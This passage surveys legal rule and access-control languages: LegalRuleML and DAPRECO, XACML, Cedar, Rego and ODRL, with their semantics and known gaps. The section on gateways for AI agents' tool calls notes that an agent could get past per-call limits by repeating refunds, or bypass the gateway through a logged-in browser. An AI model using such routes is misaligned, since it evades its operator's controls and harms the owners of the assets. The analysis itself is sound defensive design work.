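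The file then contains the effect of using a power, but no statement that the person holds it. To list everyone who could sell the guitar, a program has to search the rules for acts that lead to ownership, and the format doesn't mark which conditions are acts. An author could write `hasPower(dealer, sell)` as an ordinary fact, but LegalRuleML does not define `hasPower`.

Immunity is even harder to express. An author can leave out any rule under which the neighbour's signature transfers Ann's car, or add a defeater that blocks the transfer. With the first option, a program cannot tell whether the author meant to protect Ann or forgot to write a rule.

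### Engines that read the rules

The standard specifies how to write rules and leaves reasoning to other software. To conform, a program only has to handle well-formed files, so it could comply and still draw absurd conclusions from them. OASIS also leaves open which logic governs words such as "obligatory". *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (2022) describes their meaning as underspecified, so any logic of obligation may be applied.

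This makes the format flexible, but different engines can draw different conclusions from the same file. If one defeasible rule obliges a firm to keep a record and another obliges it to delete that record, a defeasible engine that finds no priority between the rules derives neither obligation. An engine that treats both rules as strict finds a contradiction.

SPINdle, which reasons in defeasible logic, is the engine that appears most often with LegalRuleML. The Australian research centre NICTA supplied it for testing the standard, and Palmirani, Martoni and colleagues name it as the engine for checking compliance with data protection law. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) describes how to translate LegalRuleML rules into defeasible logic. The 2022 work instead connects them to TPTP, a common input format for theorem provers.

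### DAPRECO: data protection law in 966 formulas

The largest published encoding in 2020 was DAPRECO, which covers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) reports 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. Robaldo wrote them in about four months, using a purpose-built editor to select each passage, enter its formula and save it in LegalRuleML with a link to the passage.

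The formulas use input/output logic, in which rules turn facts into results. Constitutive rules first classify the facts, for example by marking a use of data as lawful. Obligation and permission rules then apply to the classified facts. Robaldo and colleagues add reification, which names an event or state so that other statements can refer to it. This helps when one duty depends on another. Under the GDPR, for example, a company that must erase data it has made public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who hold copies. DAPRECO therefore gives each obligation and permission an extra constitutive rule recording that somebody has it. One such rule for each would account for 347 of the 619 constitutive rules.

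In DAPRECO, a general rule includes the condition that a particular exception can't be derived, instead of relying on Override. For example, consent makes the use of data lawful unless the exception for children applies, and that exception applies if the person is under the minimum age, which is 16 by default.

With this method, a program that doesn't know a person's age cannot derive the exception, so it treats the consent as valid. Someone must also link each exception to the default rule by hand. Robaldo and colleagues show how to add a French age limit of 14, but their printed rule never triggers the exception that would switch off the default of 16, so both age limits would apply at once.

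DAPRECO also stores competing interpretations. In an invented example, an Italian court treats any unauthorized access as a data breach, a Spanish court also requires a breach of security, and a French court excludes access during a security test. LegalRuleML marks the three interpretations as incompatible. Whether a company that stores data for others must report the access depends on which interpretation applies.

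### Checks on DAPRECO's quality

Lawyers have to check such formulas because writing them involves legal choices. In *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos first tested whether lawyers could read them. Four legal evaluators, two of whom knew the logic of obligation, looked at encodings of two GDPR provisions in three versions. They answered seven yes/no questions, such as whether they could find the premise, tell an obligation from a permission and restate the formula in their own words.

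| Version | All four evaluators | The two without logic |
|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML with comments | 60.6% no | 100% no |
| Automatic rendering in rough English | 40.9% yes | 45.5% yes |
| The same, reworked by hand | 97.7% yes | 95.5% yes |

The sample is tiny, and the answers measure whether the evaluators thought they understood, not whether they were right. Bartolini and colleagues left the analysis of the evaluators' legal feedback and the validation of the whole encoding to later work. The version that lawyers could read also needed manual work for every formula, which would be a lot for 966 formulas.

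Article 7(1), one of the two provisions, shows why the check matters. It requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove that the person consented. The formula applies only if the company has nominated a separate "processor" to handle the data, a condition the article doesn't contain. It therefore imposes no duty on a company that handles the data itself, unless another rule treats that company as its own processor. The hand-made version lists "processor" among the concepts missing from the article, so a lawyer can notice the problem there.

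### Criticisms and recent work

Robaldo and colleagues, who chose the format, call XML "rather verbose" and printed their formulas in logical notation to save space. A condition as short as "w is a data subject" takes four lines of XML. OASIS offers a compact form that omits redundant tags, and the length may matter less because programs exchange these files and people need not read them. But the tags aren't the only difficulty, since Bartolini and colleagues found that even computer scientists needed repeated explanations of the formulas.

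A related complaint is that the standard lists its elements but gives no method for encoding a text with them, so two people may encode the same text differently. Bartolini and colleagues quote this complaint from an article whose first author, Adam Wyner, is one of the standard's editors.

LegalRuleML has few tools, and most come from the projects that developed the standard. There is little evidence of wider use. When the committee put LegalRuleML forward as a standard, OASIS recorded four statements of use. One came from Robaldo, and the others came from the institutions of Wyner (Swansea University), Governatori (the Australian agency CSIRO's Data61) and Monica Palmirani, the committee's other co-chair (a research centre in Bologna). In 2020 Robaldo and colleagues attributed the lack of large encodings to nested operators, which make formulas hard to read and correct, and proposed their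 flatter style as the remedy. Others have built on the result, DAPRECO. For example, Frank (2023), in a bachelor's thesis, used it to write rules in SHACL, a web standard for checking data.

The recent work closest to LegalRuleML uses language models to produce rules in other notations. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates statutes into a logic that combines defeasible rules with obligations, and *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) generates decision models that a computer can run. A converter could put the defeasible rules into LegalRuleML, but someone would still have to add the sources, dates and competing interpretations.

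## XACML and later authorization languages: deciding each request

OASIS left reasoning with LegalRuleML files to other software. For XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), it specified the answer an evaluator must return when asked whether a particular person or program may perform a particular action on a particular asset now.

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) describes large companies whose security rules come from the legal, finance, personnel and computing departments. Mail servers, remote-access systems and other platforms each enforce those rules through their own settings. Changing a rule is therefore expensive and unreliable, and nobody can get an overall view of the safeguards in force. XACML is meant to solve this by offering one language for all of the rules.

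### From request to answer

XACML divides the work between several components. The policy enforcement point guards the asset, and may be part of a web server or an email program. The policy decision point is the evaluator. Policy information points supply attributes, which are facts about the requester, the asset, the action or the circumstances, such as a job title or today's date. A request goes through these steps:

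1. Administrators write policies and make them available to the decision point.
2. A person or program sends a request to the enforcement point.
3. The enforcement point passes the request to a translator called the context handler, which puts it into XACML's standard form and forwards it to the decision point.
4. The decision point evaluates the policies that match. If it needs further attributes, the context handler fetches them from an information point.
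5. The decision point returns one of four answers, sometimes with instructions attached.
6. The enforcement point carries out the instructions and then gives or refuses access.

An XACML decision is only as reliable as the attributes it uses. A policy can require an attribute to come from a named issuer, so that "physician" counts only if the hospital's directory supplied it. This gives some protection against a requester who invents facts, which is a danger with an unrestricted eFLINT interpreter. The standard does not specify how the components establish trust in one another.

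The four answers are:

- **Permit:** the policies allow the request.
- **Deny:** the policies refuse it.
- **NotApplicable:** no policy applies to the request.
- **Indeterminate:** the evaluator could not decide, for example because an attribute was missing or the network failed.

The enforcement point has to turn a NotApplicable or Indeterminate decision into access or refusal. Under the standard, a deny-biased enforcement point refuses access, a permit-biased one grants it, and the behaviour of a basic one is undefined. In one of the standard's examples, a company lets anybody with a company email address do anything, and an outsider called Bart Simpson asks to read his medical record. The decision is NotApplicable. According to the accompanying explanation, the enforcement point must therefore refuse access, but the binding part of the standard requires this only of a deny-biased enforcement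 point.

### Rules, policies and policy sets

A rule has a target that selects the requests it applies to, an optional condition that adds a further test, and an effect, either Permit or Deny. A policy groups rules and specifies a combining algorithm that turns their results into one. A policy set does the same for policies and other policy sets.

OASIS uses "rule" in place of "right", "privilege" and "permission". A rule with the effect Permit therefore does not specify who would otherwise have had a claim against the requester.

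Two rules from the standard's medical example can conflict. Patients may read their own records, and administrators may not read or write the medical parts of any patient's record. In simplified markup:

```
<Policy RuleCombiningAlgId="deny-overrides">
  <Rule RuleId="own-record" Effect="Permit">
    <Target>    action = read, asset = medical record </Target>
    <Condition> requester's patient number = record's patient number </Condition>
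  </Rule>
  <Rule RuleId="no-administrators" Effect="Deny">
    <Target>    role = administrator, asset = medical part of a record </Target>
  </Rule>
</Policy>
```

Suppose Dana, an administrator at the hospital, is also a patient there and asks to read her own treatment notes. The first rule returns Permit and the second returns Deny. Dana cannot read her notes under deny-overrides, where a single Deny decides the result, but she can under permit-overrides, where a single Permit does. The table adds other algorithms and two more cases. In one, the evaluator cannot determine Dana's role, so the second rule returns Indeterminate. In the other, a visitor who is neither a patient nor an administrator makes the request.

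| Combining algorithm | Dana | Dana, role unknown | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, with the ban listed first | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

In the last row, a failed lookup changes Dana's result from Deny to Permit. Deny-overrides prevents this only if the policy writer has marked the role as an attribute that must be present. Otherwise, if the directory has no role for Dana, the ban doesn't match and she gets Permit.

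A decision point can list the missing attributes so that the enforcement point can add them and try again. It may withhold the list for security reasons.

A combining algorithm ranks rules by their effect or their position, whereas an author using LegalRuleML ranks them in pairs. For example, the Australian credit rules from the previous section contain a general ban, an exception for licence holders and, in the extended version, a court ban that defeats the exception. Under deny-overrides, the general ban would stop every licence holder, and under permit-overrides, a licence would defeat the court ban. First-applicable gives the right results if the author lists the court ban first, then the licence and then the general ban. The order of the list then sets the legal priorities, so an editor who rearranges it changes the rules.

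### An obligation is an instruction to the software

In XACML, an obligation is an operation that the enforcement point must perform along with the decision, such as "log this access". In the medical example, physicians may write to the records of their own patients provided that the enforcement point emails the patient. The policy places no duty on the physician and gives the patient no claim that a program could track. An eFLINT duty, which has a holder and a claimant, would allow such tracking.

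The standard does not define any particular obligations, so policy writers and enforcement point operators must agree on what each one means. A deny-biased enforcement point must refuse access if it does not understand an obligation attached to a Permit, whereas a permit-biased one gives access anyway. A Deny can also carry an obligation, such as alerting the security team. If a permit-biased enforcement point cannot send the alert, it lets the requester in. Policy writers can instead attach "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore.

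The decision point also drops any obligation whose rule or policy produced a different result from the final decision, so an obligation to log a permitted access is lost if another rule turns the result into Deny. Under deny-unless-permit, the evaluator may check rules in any order and stop at the first Permit. If two rules permit a request and only one requires logging, whether the access is logged depends on which rule the evaluator checks first. OASIS recommends an ordered algorithm where this is unacceptable.

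### Delegation: the nearest thing to a power

Ordinary XACML decides what people may do with assets, but does not control who may write the policies. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2014), a draft for public review, adds that control. It is meant for cases such as when a manager going on holiday lets a colleague approve expense reports.

A policy may name its issuer. The evaluator trusts a policy without an issuer, and uses a policy with one only if it can trace the issuer's authority back to a trusted policy. The profile's example concerns a printer:

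| Policy | Issuer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, so trusted | Carol may issue policies that let employees print |
| 2 | Carol | Bob may issue such policies |
| 3 | Mallory | Alice may print |
| 4 | Bob | Alice may print |

When Alice, an employee, tries to print, policies 3 and 4 both return Permit. The evaluator then checks their issuers. For policy 4, it generates a new request to check whether Bob may issue a policy about Alice's use of the printer. Policy 2 permits this. The evaluator makes the same check for Carol, who issued policy 2, and policy 1 permits that. Policy 1 is trusted, so the chain is complete and policy 4 allows Alice to print. The evaluator ignores policy 3 because nothing authorizes Mallory to issue it.

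In Hohfeld's terms, Carol has a power to give Bob a power, and Mallory has a disability. But these powers cover only permissions and refusals, so a policy issuer cannot create a duty for Alice to pay for the paper.

Several questions that matter for a legal power remain open or depend on the installation:

- **Revocation.** The profile prescribes no model. It suggests that the issuer could remove a policy, that a senior administrator could remove any policy, or that removal could itself be an action under access control.
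- **Loss of office.** Suppose Bob could issue policies only because he was an administrator, and he has since left that post. An evaluator that uses current attributes ignores his grant to Alice, and one that uses historical attributes still honours it. The evaluator must follow one approach throughout, although the law may treat different grants differently.
- **Depth.** An administrator can limit how many times people pass authority on, but OASIS notes that nobody can strictly enforce the limit. A person with access can always perform the operation for somebody else. The same would apply to an AI agent that prints documents at another AI agent's request.
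- **Interference.** If two issuers permit the same access and one attaches an obligation that the enforcement point cannot recognize, the result may be a refusal. One issuer can thus block what the other granted. The profile suggests allowing only certain obligations, or allowing them only in trusted policies.

### XACML 4.0

OASIS's XACML committee published the first drafts of a redesign on 18 February 2026. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) defines the concepts and the evaluation procedure independently of any file format. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is now only the XML form of ACAL, and *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) is the form for JSON, a more compact data format that most web services use. All three are early committee drafts, and XACML 3.0 was still the approved standard when they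 appeared.

The redesign simplifies the structure by letting policies contain other policies, which makes policy sets unnecessary, and by removing separate targets from rules. Obligations and advice become two types of "notice". Short names can replace the long identifiers that make XACML 3.0 files hard to read. However, an obligation is still an operation for the enforcement point to perform, and the language still uses the term "rule" in place of "right" and "permission".

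OASIS's *Minutes 11 December 2025 TC Meeting* (2025) list two of the committee's three voting members as present, including Steven Legg, an editor of the drafts.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2025) drafts standard messages between enforcement points and decision points. With these messages, an enforcement point does not need to know how the decision point works, so a company could replace an XACML evaluator with one for another language.

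### Cedar and Rego

Cedar, which Amazon released as open source in 2023, gives up some of XACML's flexibility so that programs can analyse its policies. The following rules for a shop allow refunds of up to $100, except on orders whose payment is in dispute:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
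when { resource.disputed };
```

Cedar has a single combining algorithm, which allows a request if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does, and otherwise refuses it. An author who wants an exception to a "forbid" has to write it into that policy. The language has no loops or user-defined functions, so a program can translate policies into logical formulas for a solver. The solver can then check whether any possible request would get a different answer after an edit, which testing individual requests cannot establish.

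Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of the language in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer, and proved that:

- Cedar allows a request only if some "permit" policy matches.
- A matching "forbid" policy always leads to a refusal.
- The order of the policies makes no difference.
- Policies that pass Cedar's validator, which compares them with a declared list of data types, cannot fail during evaluation except in a few known ways, such as arithmetic overflow or a missing record.
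- The translation into logical formulas is exact, so the analysis neither misses differences nor invents them.

These proofs cover only the model. Companies run a separate evaluator written in Rust, which the developers compare with the model on large numbers of random inputs. The proofs also can't show that a policy matches what the asset's owner wanted.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source evaluator that the company Styra started in 2016. It descends from Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A Rego query can return any data, such as a list of reasons for a refusal, as well as a yes or no. Authors define their own way of combining rules, and they can call many built-in functions, including one that fetches data over the web. This freedom makes a complete analysis of the kind Cedar allows much harder. The refund rules in Rego are:

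```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "refund"
  input.amount <= 100
  not disputed
}

disputed if data.orders[input.order].disputed
```

Both versions mistakenly allow the refund if the order is missing from the shop's data. Rego cannot establish that the order is disputed, so `not disputed` holds. In Cedar, the missing record causes an error in the "forbid" policy, so the evaluator skips that policy and the "permit" policy takes effect. Cedar's validator does not catch this because it cannot rule out errors caused by missing records. In both languages, the policy author can fix the problem by permitting a refund only if the order is recorded as undisputed.

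### Checking tool calls by AI agents

An AI agent acts on other people's assets mostly by calling tools, such as one that issues refunds. Developers can put a gateway between the agent and its tools as an enforcement point. For each call, the gateway sends the evaluator the user's identity, the name of the tool and the arguments, such as the amount and the order number. If the evaluator returns a refusal, the gateway blocks the call.

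Amazon introduced a service of this kind for AI agents in December 2025. It uses Cedar as its policy language and can draft policies from English descriptions. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in 2026, accepts both Rego and Cedar policies.

Such checks are more precise than the older controls. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that instructions in a prompt can fail and that blocking a whole tool or website is a coarse measure. A policy can allow the refund tool only for small amounts, and the evaluator applies that limit whatever the AI agent says. But the gateway usually enforces the rules of whoever runs the AI agent. The owner of an asset on another company's server has no say in those rules unless the owner's terms reach the evaluator in some form.

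A refusal also gives an AI agent little information about anybody's rights. If the enforcement point is deny-biased, a refusal may mean that the owner has forbidden the action, that no policy covers it, or that a server was down. Only the first is a prohibition, and in the other two cases it may make sense for the agent to ask the owner.

### What a decision on each request cannot cover

An authorization decision applies to the moment of the request. In XACML, the evaluator uses the date of the decision request and must treat each attribute as fixed once it has first tested it. If a subscription expires halfway through a download, nothing happens unless the enforcement point sends a new request. Once the file is on the user's computer, the evaluator cannot control whether the user resells it or deletes it after thirty days. ODRL, the subject of the next section, was designed to state terms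 of use such as a ban on resale or a deadline for deletion.

A series of permitted requests can also add up to a forbidden result. An AI agent limited to $100 per refund can issue three $100 refunds on the same order. Similarly, a consultant who may read the files of either of two competing clients, but not both, can request them one client at a time. A policy can express both limits, but only if some program records earlier actions and supplies them as attributes.

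Omissions are harder, because a person who fails to do something sends no request. If Ben keeps Ann's bicycle after Friday, an enforcement point has nothing to intercept. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that XACML does not directly include obligations and powers in the legal sense, and that the law may require users to take actions that software cannot enforce. They conclude that systems must also be able to observe violations and respond with penalties or compensation.

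Finally, the policies do not affect acts that bypass the enforcement point. If an AI agent has a refund tool behind a gateway and also a web browser logged in to the shop's payment provider, it can issue a refund of any size through the browser. Cedar's proofs would still hold, because the evaluator would never receive the request.

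## ODRL: stating terms of use, and the dispute over what they mean

Many of an owner's terms cover what the recipient may do after getting access, such as whether they may print a photograph, pass it on, or keep it beyond the end of the year. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) puts such terms into a file that can travel with the asset. Its designers intended the first versions, from around 2000, for digital rights management, the technology publishers use to restrict copying. People now also use it to write data licences, privacy policies and access rules.

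### What a policy contains

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines a policy as a group of one or more rules. A rule concerns an action, usually on an asset, and is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. It can name an assigner, the party that issues it, and an assignee, the party that receives it. Policies come in three types:

- A set is any combination of rules, and need not name anybody.
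- An offer names the assigner and makes terms known, but grants nothing.
- An agreement names both parties and grants the terms.

In simplified form, an agreement about a photograph looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "Agreement",
  "assigner": "Ann",
  "assignee": "Ben",
  "permission": {
    "action": "print", "target": "photo",
    "refinement": "resolution <= 1200 dpi",
    "constraint": "date < 2027-01-01",
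    "duty": { "action": "compensate", "refinement": "payAmount = 5 euros" }
  },
  "prohibition": {
    "action": "distribute", "target": "photo",
    "remedy": { "action": "compensate", "refinement": "payAmount = 50 euros" }
  },
  "obligation": {
    "action": "delete", "target": "photo",
    "constraint": "date < 2027-02-01",
    "consequence": { "action": "compensate", "refinement": "payAmount = 10 euros" }
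  }
}
```

In plain English, the policy reads: "Ben may print Ann's photo before 1 January 2027, at up to 1200 dots per inch, once he has paid her 5 euros. He may not distribute it, and if he does, he must pay her 50 euros. He must delete it before 1 February 2027, and if he doesn't, he must pay her 10 euros and still delete it."

A refinement narrows the action, so printing at 2400 dots per inch is not the kind of printing that Ann has permitted. A constraint is a condition on the whole rule. A duty inside a permission must be fulfilled before the permitted action, so Ben must pay before he prints. ODRL calls a standalone duty an obligation.

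Remedies and consequences are further duties. A remedy applies when someone breaches a prohibition, and once Ben has paid the 50 euros, the prohibition counts as not infringed. A consequence applies when someone fails to fulfil a duty, and they must then fulfil both. After January Ben can no longer delete the photo "before 1 February", so W3C advises implementers to find a way of relaxing the date to let him fulfil the duty late.

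W3C defines a permission as "the ability to exercise an Action over an Asset" and a prohibition as the inability to do so. These definitions treat permission as ability. XACML does the same, but it has an enforcement point that can refuse a request, whereas an ODRL file does not stop Ben from emailing the photo to a friend.

Every action falls under one of two general actions, "use" and "transfer" (handing over ownership). Printing is a kind of use, so a policy that permits printing and prohibits use contains a conflict. The policy's author can choose whether permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or a conflict makes the whole policy void. By default the policy is void, as it is when merged policies conflict and name different strategies.

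These strategies are coarser than LegalRuleML's priorities between pairs of rules, and they fail on the Australian credit rules just as XACML's permit-overrides and deny-overrides do. An author would have to write the exceptions into the constraints instead.

Communities can add their own terms in a profile. For example, a music service might define remixing as a kind of use, and any program that evaluates the service's policies has to support that profile.

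### Actions that resemble powers

ODRL has no element for a legal power, but three of its actions come close:

- `transfer` hands over ownership, as in selling or giving.
- `grantUse` lets the assignee write policies on the asset for third parties.
- `nextPolicy`, which usually accompanies `grantUse` as a duty, fixes the terms that those third parties get.

*A critical reflection on ODRL* (Kebede, Sileno and Van Engers, 2020) applies these actions to a case of delegation. Company X, in the Netherlands, keeps a registry of patient data. It wants to let company Y, in Belgium, use the data and give a third company, Z, access to it.

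| Encoding | Does X keep its own rights? | How far can permission travel? |
|---|---|---|
| X permits Y to `transfer` the data | No, ownership passes to Y | Any distance, since each new owner can transfer again |
| X permits Y to `grantUse`, with reading as the next policy | Yes | To Z, and no further |
| The same, but the next policy contains a `grantUse` of its own | Yes | One step beyond Z |

No version lets X keep its rights while permission passes down a chain of unknown length, which the XACML delegation profile allows. The nested version is also hard for someone reading the file to recognise as delegation.

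A rule can permit or prohibit these actions, but their legal effect is defined only in prose. Kebede and colleagues found no general machine-readable way to describe what an action changes. An ODRL policy can therefore prohibit a dealer from selling a guitar left for display, but it cannot express that an ordinary customer who bought the guitar anyway would own it.

### A duty that leaves a choice

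The best-known complaint by Kebede and colleagues concerns the word "duty". In one of their policies, company X permits company Y to use a dataset, with a duty to pay 500 euros. Y can choose not to pay and go without the data, and it will not have violated the policy. In Hohfeld's terms, Y has a power, because it can give itself permission to use the data by paying. ODRL uses the same Duty class for an unconditional obligation to pay 2,000 euros, which is a duty in the ordinary sense.

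The double meaning makes consequences hard to apply. If Y hasn't paid, the permission does not hold, so it is unclear what violation would trigger a consequence. One of W3C's examples has this problem. A person may distribute an organisation's dataset after crediting the Australian government, and anyone who "does not fulfil the duty" or distributes the data without giving credit must accept tracking. Taken literally, a recipient who never distributes the data, and so never credits the government, must accept tracking too.

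The other main gap is change over time. Patients can withdraw consent under European data protection law, but ODRL cannot state that a patient's withdrawal ends a company's permission. An author can give a permission an end date, which helps only if the date is known in advance. W3C lets a publisher mark a policy as replaced, and a program must then treat the old policy as void and fetch the new one. This covers an owner who issues new terms, but it does not specify who has the power to replace an agreement or which events cause it to be replaced.

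The model also does not describe how an offer becomes an agreement. In Hohfeld's example, a letter offering land for sale gives the recipient the power to bind both sides by accepting. In ODRL, the offer and the agreement are separate files, and some other program or person has to turn the offer into an agreement.

Kebede and colleagues also found ODRL's party roles too coarse. An assigner might be the author of the rule or the party owed the duty, and these can be different people. The core model does not distinguish the person who has a duty from the person who carries it out, such as a carer acting for a patient.

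Grunwell and Sahama had earlier concluded that ODRL could represent delegated access to health records, since constraints and duties can state who receives access, for which actions and until when. Kebede and colleagues reply that this holds for policies that stay fixed, but that consent can change. They planned to use ideas from eFLINT, which computes how acts change permissions and duties. W3C's community group has since accepted part of the complaint about duties in its draft semantics, where a duty inside a permission is now a "condition".

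### Three places to put "in the US"

People can also disagree about a policy with no powers, duties or changes over time. *Towards ODRL 3.0*, a 2026 Ghent University paper by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, gives the example of a band that does not want its songs downloaded in the US. The policy prohibits downloading, with a condition that the location, which ODRL calls `spatial`, equals the US. ODRL allows this condition on the action, the assignee or the rule.

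Each place allows several readings. With one plausible reading for each, the results for two listeners differ:

| Where the condition goes | One reading | A French tourist downloads a song in New York | An American downloads it in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the action | The device is in the US | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| On the assignee | The user is a US citizen | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
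| On the rule | The prohibition applies if the program evaluates the policy in the US | Depends on where the program runs | Depends on where the program runs |

A condition on the action could equally concern the location of the server or the internet provider. A condition on the assignee could cover anyone who is in the US when the download starts, or only people who stay there throughout. ODRL's vocabulary defines `spatial` only as a named area with defined borders, so a programmer has to guess whose location to look up and where to get that information.

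ODRL's editors say that a constraint on a rule describes the state of the world in which the rule takes effect, while a refinement narrows an action or selects members of a collection. Termont and colleagues doubt that this distinction serves any purpose. They want ODRL to record exactly what each condition measures and where its value comes from. A condition's position in the policy would then no longer matter, and every condition could be a refinement of the action.

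They found similar problems in other parts of the model. A rule on an album applies to each of its tracks, so nobody can write a rule for the album alone. ODRL also splits a rule with two actions into two rules, so a music distributor that wants to stop artists from both remixing and covering a song in the same recording ends up prohibiting all remixes and all covers.

### Two definitions of compliance

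A formal semantics would settle such questions by defining which events comply with a policy. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (2025), start from a state, which consists of a time, the events at that time and the values of properties such as a print's resolution. A trace is a series of states in order of time. A trace complies with a policy when both of these hold:

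1. For each obligation, some state in the trace fulfils it.
2. Every action in the trace either fulfils an obligation or a permission's duty, or complies with a permission and with all the prohibitions. If the policy lets permissions win conflicts, complying with a permission is enough.

ODRL does not specify whether a policy permits an action that none of its rules mention. For now, Bonatti and colleagues take the cautious default and treat such an action as a violation. They recommend that ODRL let authors state the default in the policy.

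With a definition, one can test whether software is correct. A monitoring program is correct if it accepts exactly the traces that comply. An access-control program is correct if it grants an action exactly when the trace would still comply afterwards. So a correct monitor will never reject, in a later audit, an action that a correct access-control program allowed. Each developer needs to prove only that their program meets the definition, not that it agrees with every other program.

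Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, use database queries instead. They store events in a table, with a row for each event and columns for its time, action, actor, asset and other features. Each rule becomes a query that selects matching rows. For a policy with only permissions, prohibitions and obligations, the events violate the policy if:

- some row matches no permission,
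- some row matches a prohibition, or
- some obligation matches no row.

An ordinary database can run these checks. Salas and colleagues add further queries for duties, remedies and consequences.

The two definitions look alike but give different results. If several parties share a duty, Bonatti and colleagues require all of them to act jointly, while Salas and colleagues require only one to act. They also differ on whether an act that fulfils an obligation needs a separate permission. One of W3C's examples has a single rule, which obliges a person to pay 500 euros. Under Bonatti and colleagues' definition, the person complies by paying. Under Salas and colleagues' definition, the person violates the policy by not paying, but also by paying, because no rule permits it. The policy's author would have to add a permission to pay.

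Both definitions have consequences that an owner is unlikely to expect. In another W3C example, a policy prohibits a company from indexing a dataset and requires it, as a remedy, to anonymise the data if it does so. W3C intends the remedy to clear the infringement. But the policy never permits indexing, so under either definition the act remains a violation even after the company has anonymised the data.

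Both definitions treat an obligation as unmet until somebody performs it, even if the deadline is far off. So under the access-control test of Bonatti and colleagues, Ben could not print Ann's photo until he had deleted it. A practical definition needs a third status for pending obligations, and W3C's draft has one.

### A payment due on Sundays

The W3C community group's draft semantics describes how an evaluator should behave. An evaluator is a program that receives a policy, a request and a description of the state of the world, such as the payments people have made so far. The draft separates obligations, conditions, consequences and remedies, which the 2018 model puts into one class. It relies on prose and worked examples.

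In one example, Sony lets Billie play a song, with a duty to pay 5 euros. The duty carries a constraint that the day is Sunday. Applying the definitions of Bonatti and colleagues (2025) and Salas and colleagues to the same cases gives different answers in two out of three:

| What happens | W3C's draft | The two academic definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Billie has never paid and plays the song on a Tuesday | Permitted | Not permitted |
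| Billie has never paid and plays it on a Sunday | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Billie pays on a Wednesday and plays it on a later Sunday | Permitted | Not permitted |

Under the draft, the constraint determines whether Billie needs to have paid, so the song is free except on Sundays. Under the academic definitions, the constraint applies to the payment itself, so only money paid on a Sunday counts. Both rules are sensible. In a later paper, *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth compare a museum that charges for Sunday visits with one whose ticket office opens only on Sundays. They attach the constraint to the visit and ask for the ODRL specification to settle which reading is correct.

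Their paper lists seven open issues, of which these also matter for ordinary licences:

- A single payment might permit any number of uses, like registering once with a website, or each use might need its own payment. ODRL does not specify which, and an author has no way to choose.
- "You may collect personal data but must delete it within a month" does not fit a permission's duty, because that duty has to come before the permitted action.
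- A duty to pay 2 euros online may fall under the bank's policy as well as the seller's. ODRL cannot state which actions a policy governs, or what happens when two policies overlap.

Even when the draft is finished, evaluators might disagree about actions that no rule mentions, because the draft makes the default an optional setting of the evaluator. Two companies could run the same policy and get opposite results. Bonatti and colleagues propose putting the default in the policy itself, which would leave the choice to the owner. In the spring of 2026, the draft's section on the evaluator's output still contained only a note that it had yet to be written.

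The Ghent group has gone furthest in turning the draft into software. It has built an evaluator, a standard format for the evaluator's reports, and a test suite, which had 68 cases by 2026. Each case contains a policy, a state of the world, sometimes a request, and the report an evaluator should return. The tests can show that two programs differ, but not which is right about the Sunday payment, because whoever writes the expected answer has already chosen a reading. Salas and colleagues describe the Ghent evaluator as incomplete because the W3C draft is itself incomplete.

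Other developers have translated ODRL into logic programs, production rules or ordinary programming languages. Termont and colleagues object that each translation covers a limited domain and interprets its conditions separately, so evaluators built for different fields will not be able to interpret each other's policies.

### When one policy is stricter than another

Before two organisations exchange data, a program may need to compare the owner's terms with the recipient's proposed use. Salas and colleagues treat both as policies. Policy p is contained in policy q, written p ⊑ q, if every record of events that complies with p also complies with q, which means p is at least as strict as q. A request fits the owner's terms if it is contained in them, and two policies are equivalent if each contains the other.

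For policies with only permissions, prohibitions and obligations, they prove a simpler test. Someone must first tidy both policies, so that no prohibition overlaps a permission or obligation and every obligation is also permitted. The request then fits the owner's terms exactly when:

1. the owner's permissions cover everything that the request would permit, and
2. for each of the owner's obligations, the request contains an obligation that is at least as specific.

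Suppose Ann's terms permit printing at up to 1200 dots per inch and oblige the user to pay at least 10 euros. All the policies below also permit payments of any size.

| Ben's request | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Print at up to 300 dpi, pay at least 10 euros | Yes | He asks for less than Ann allows and accepts her price |
| Print at up to 300 dpi, pay at least 20 euros | Yes | Any payment that meets his promise also meets her demand |
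| Print at up to 2400 dpi, pay at least 20 euros | No | Some of the printing goes beyond her permission, whatever he pays |
| Print at up to 300 dpi | No | He has not agreed to pay |

Salas and colleagues implemented the test, and the European project UPCAST uses it to help parties negotiate in data marketplaces. Amazon's Cedar offers a comparable analysis, but only for the first condition, because Cedar policies contain no obligations.

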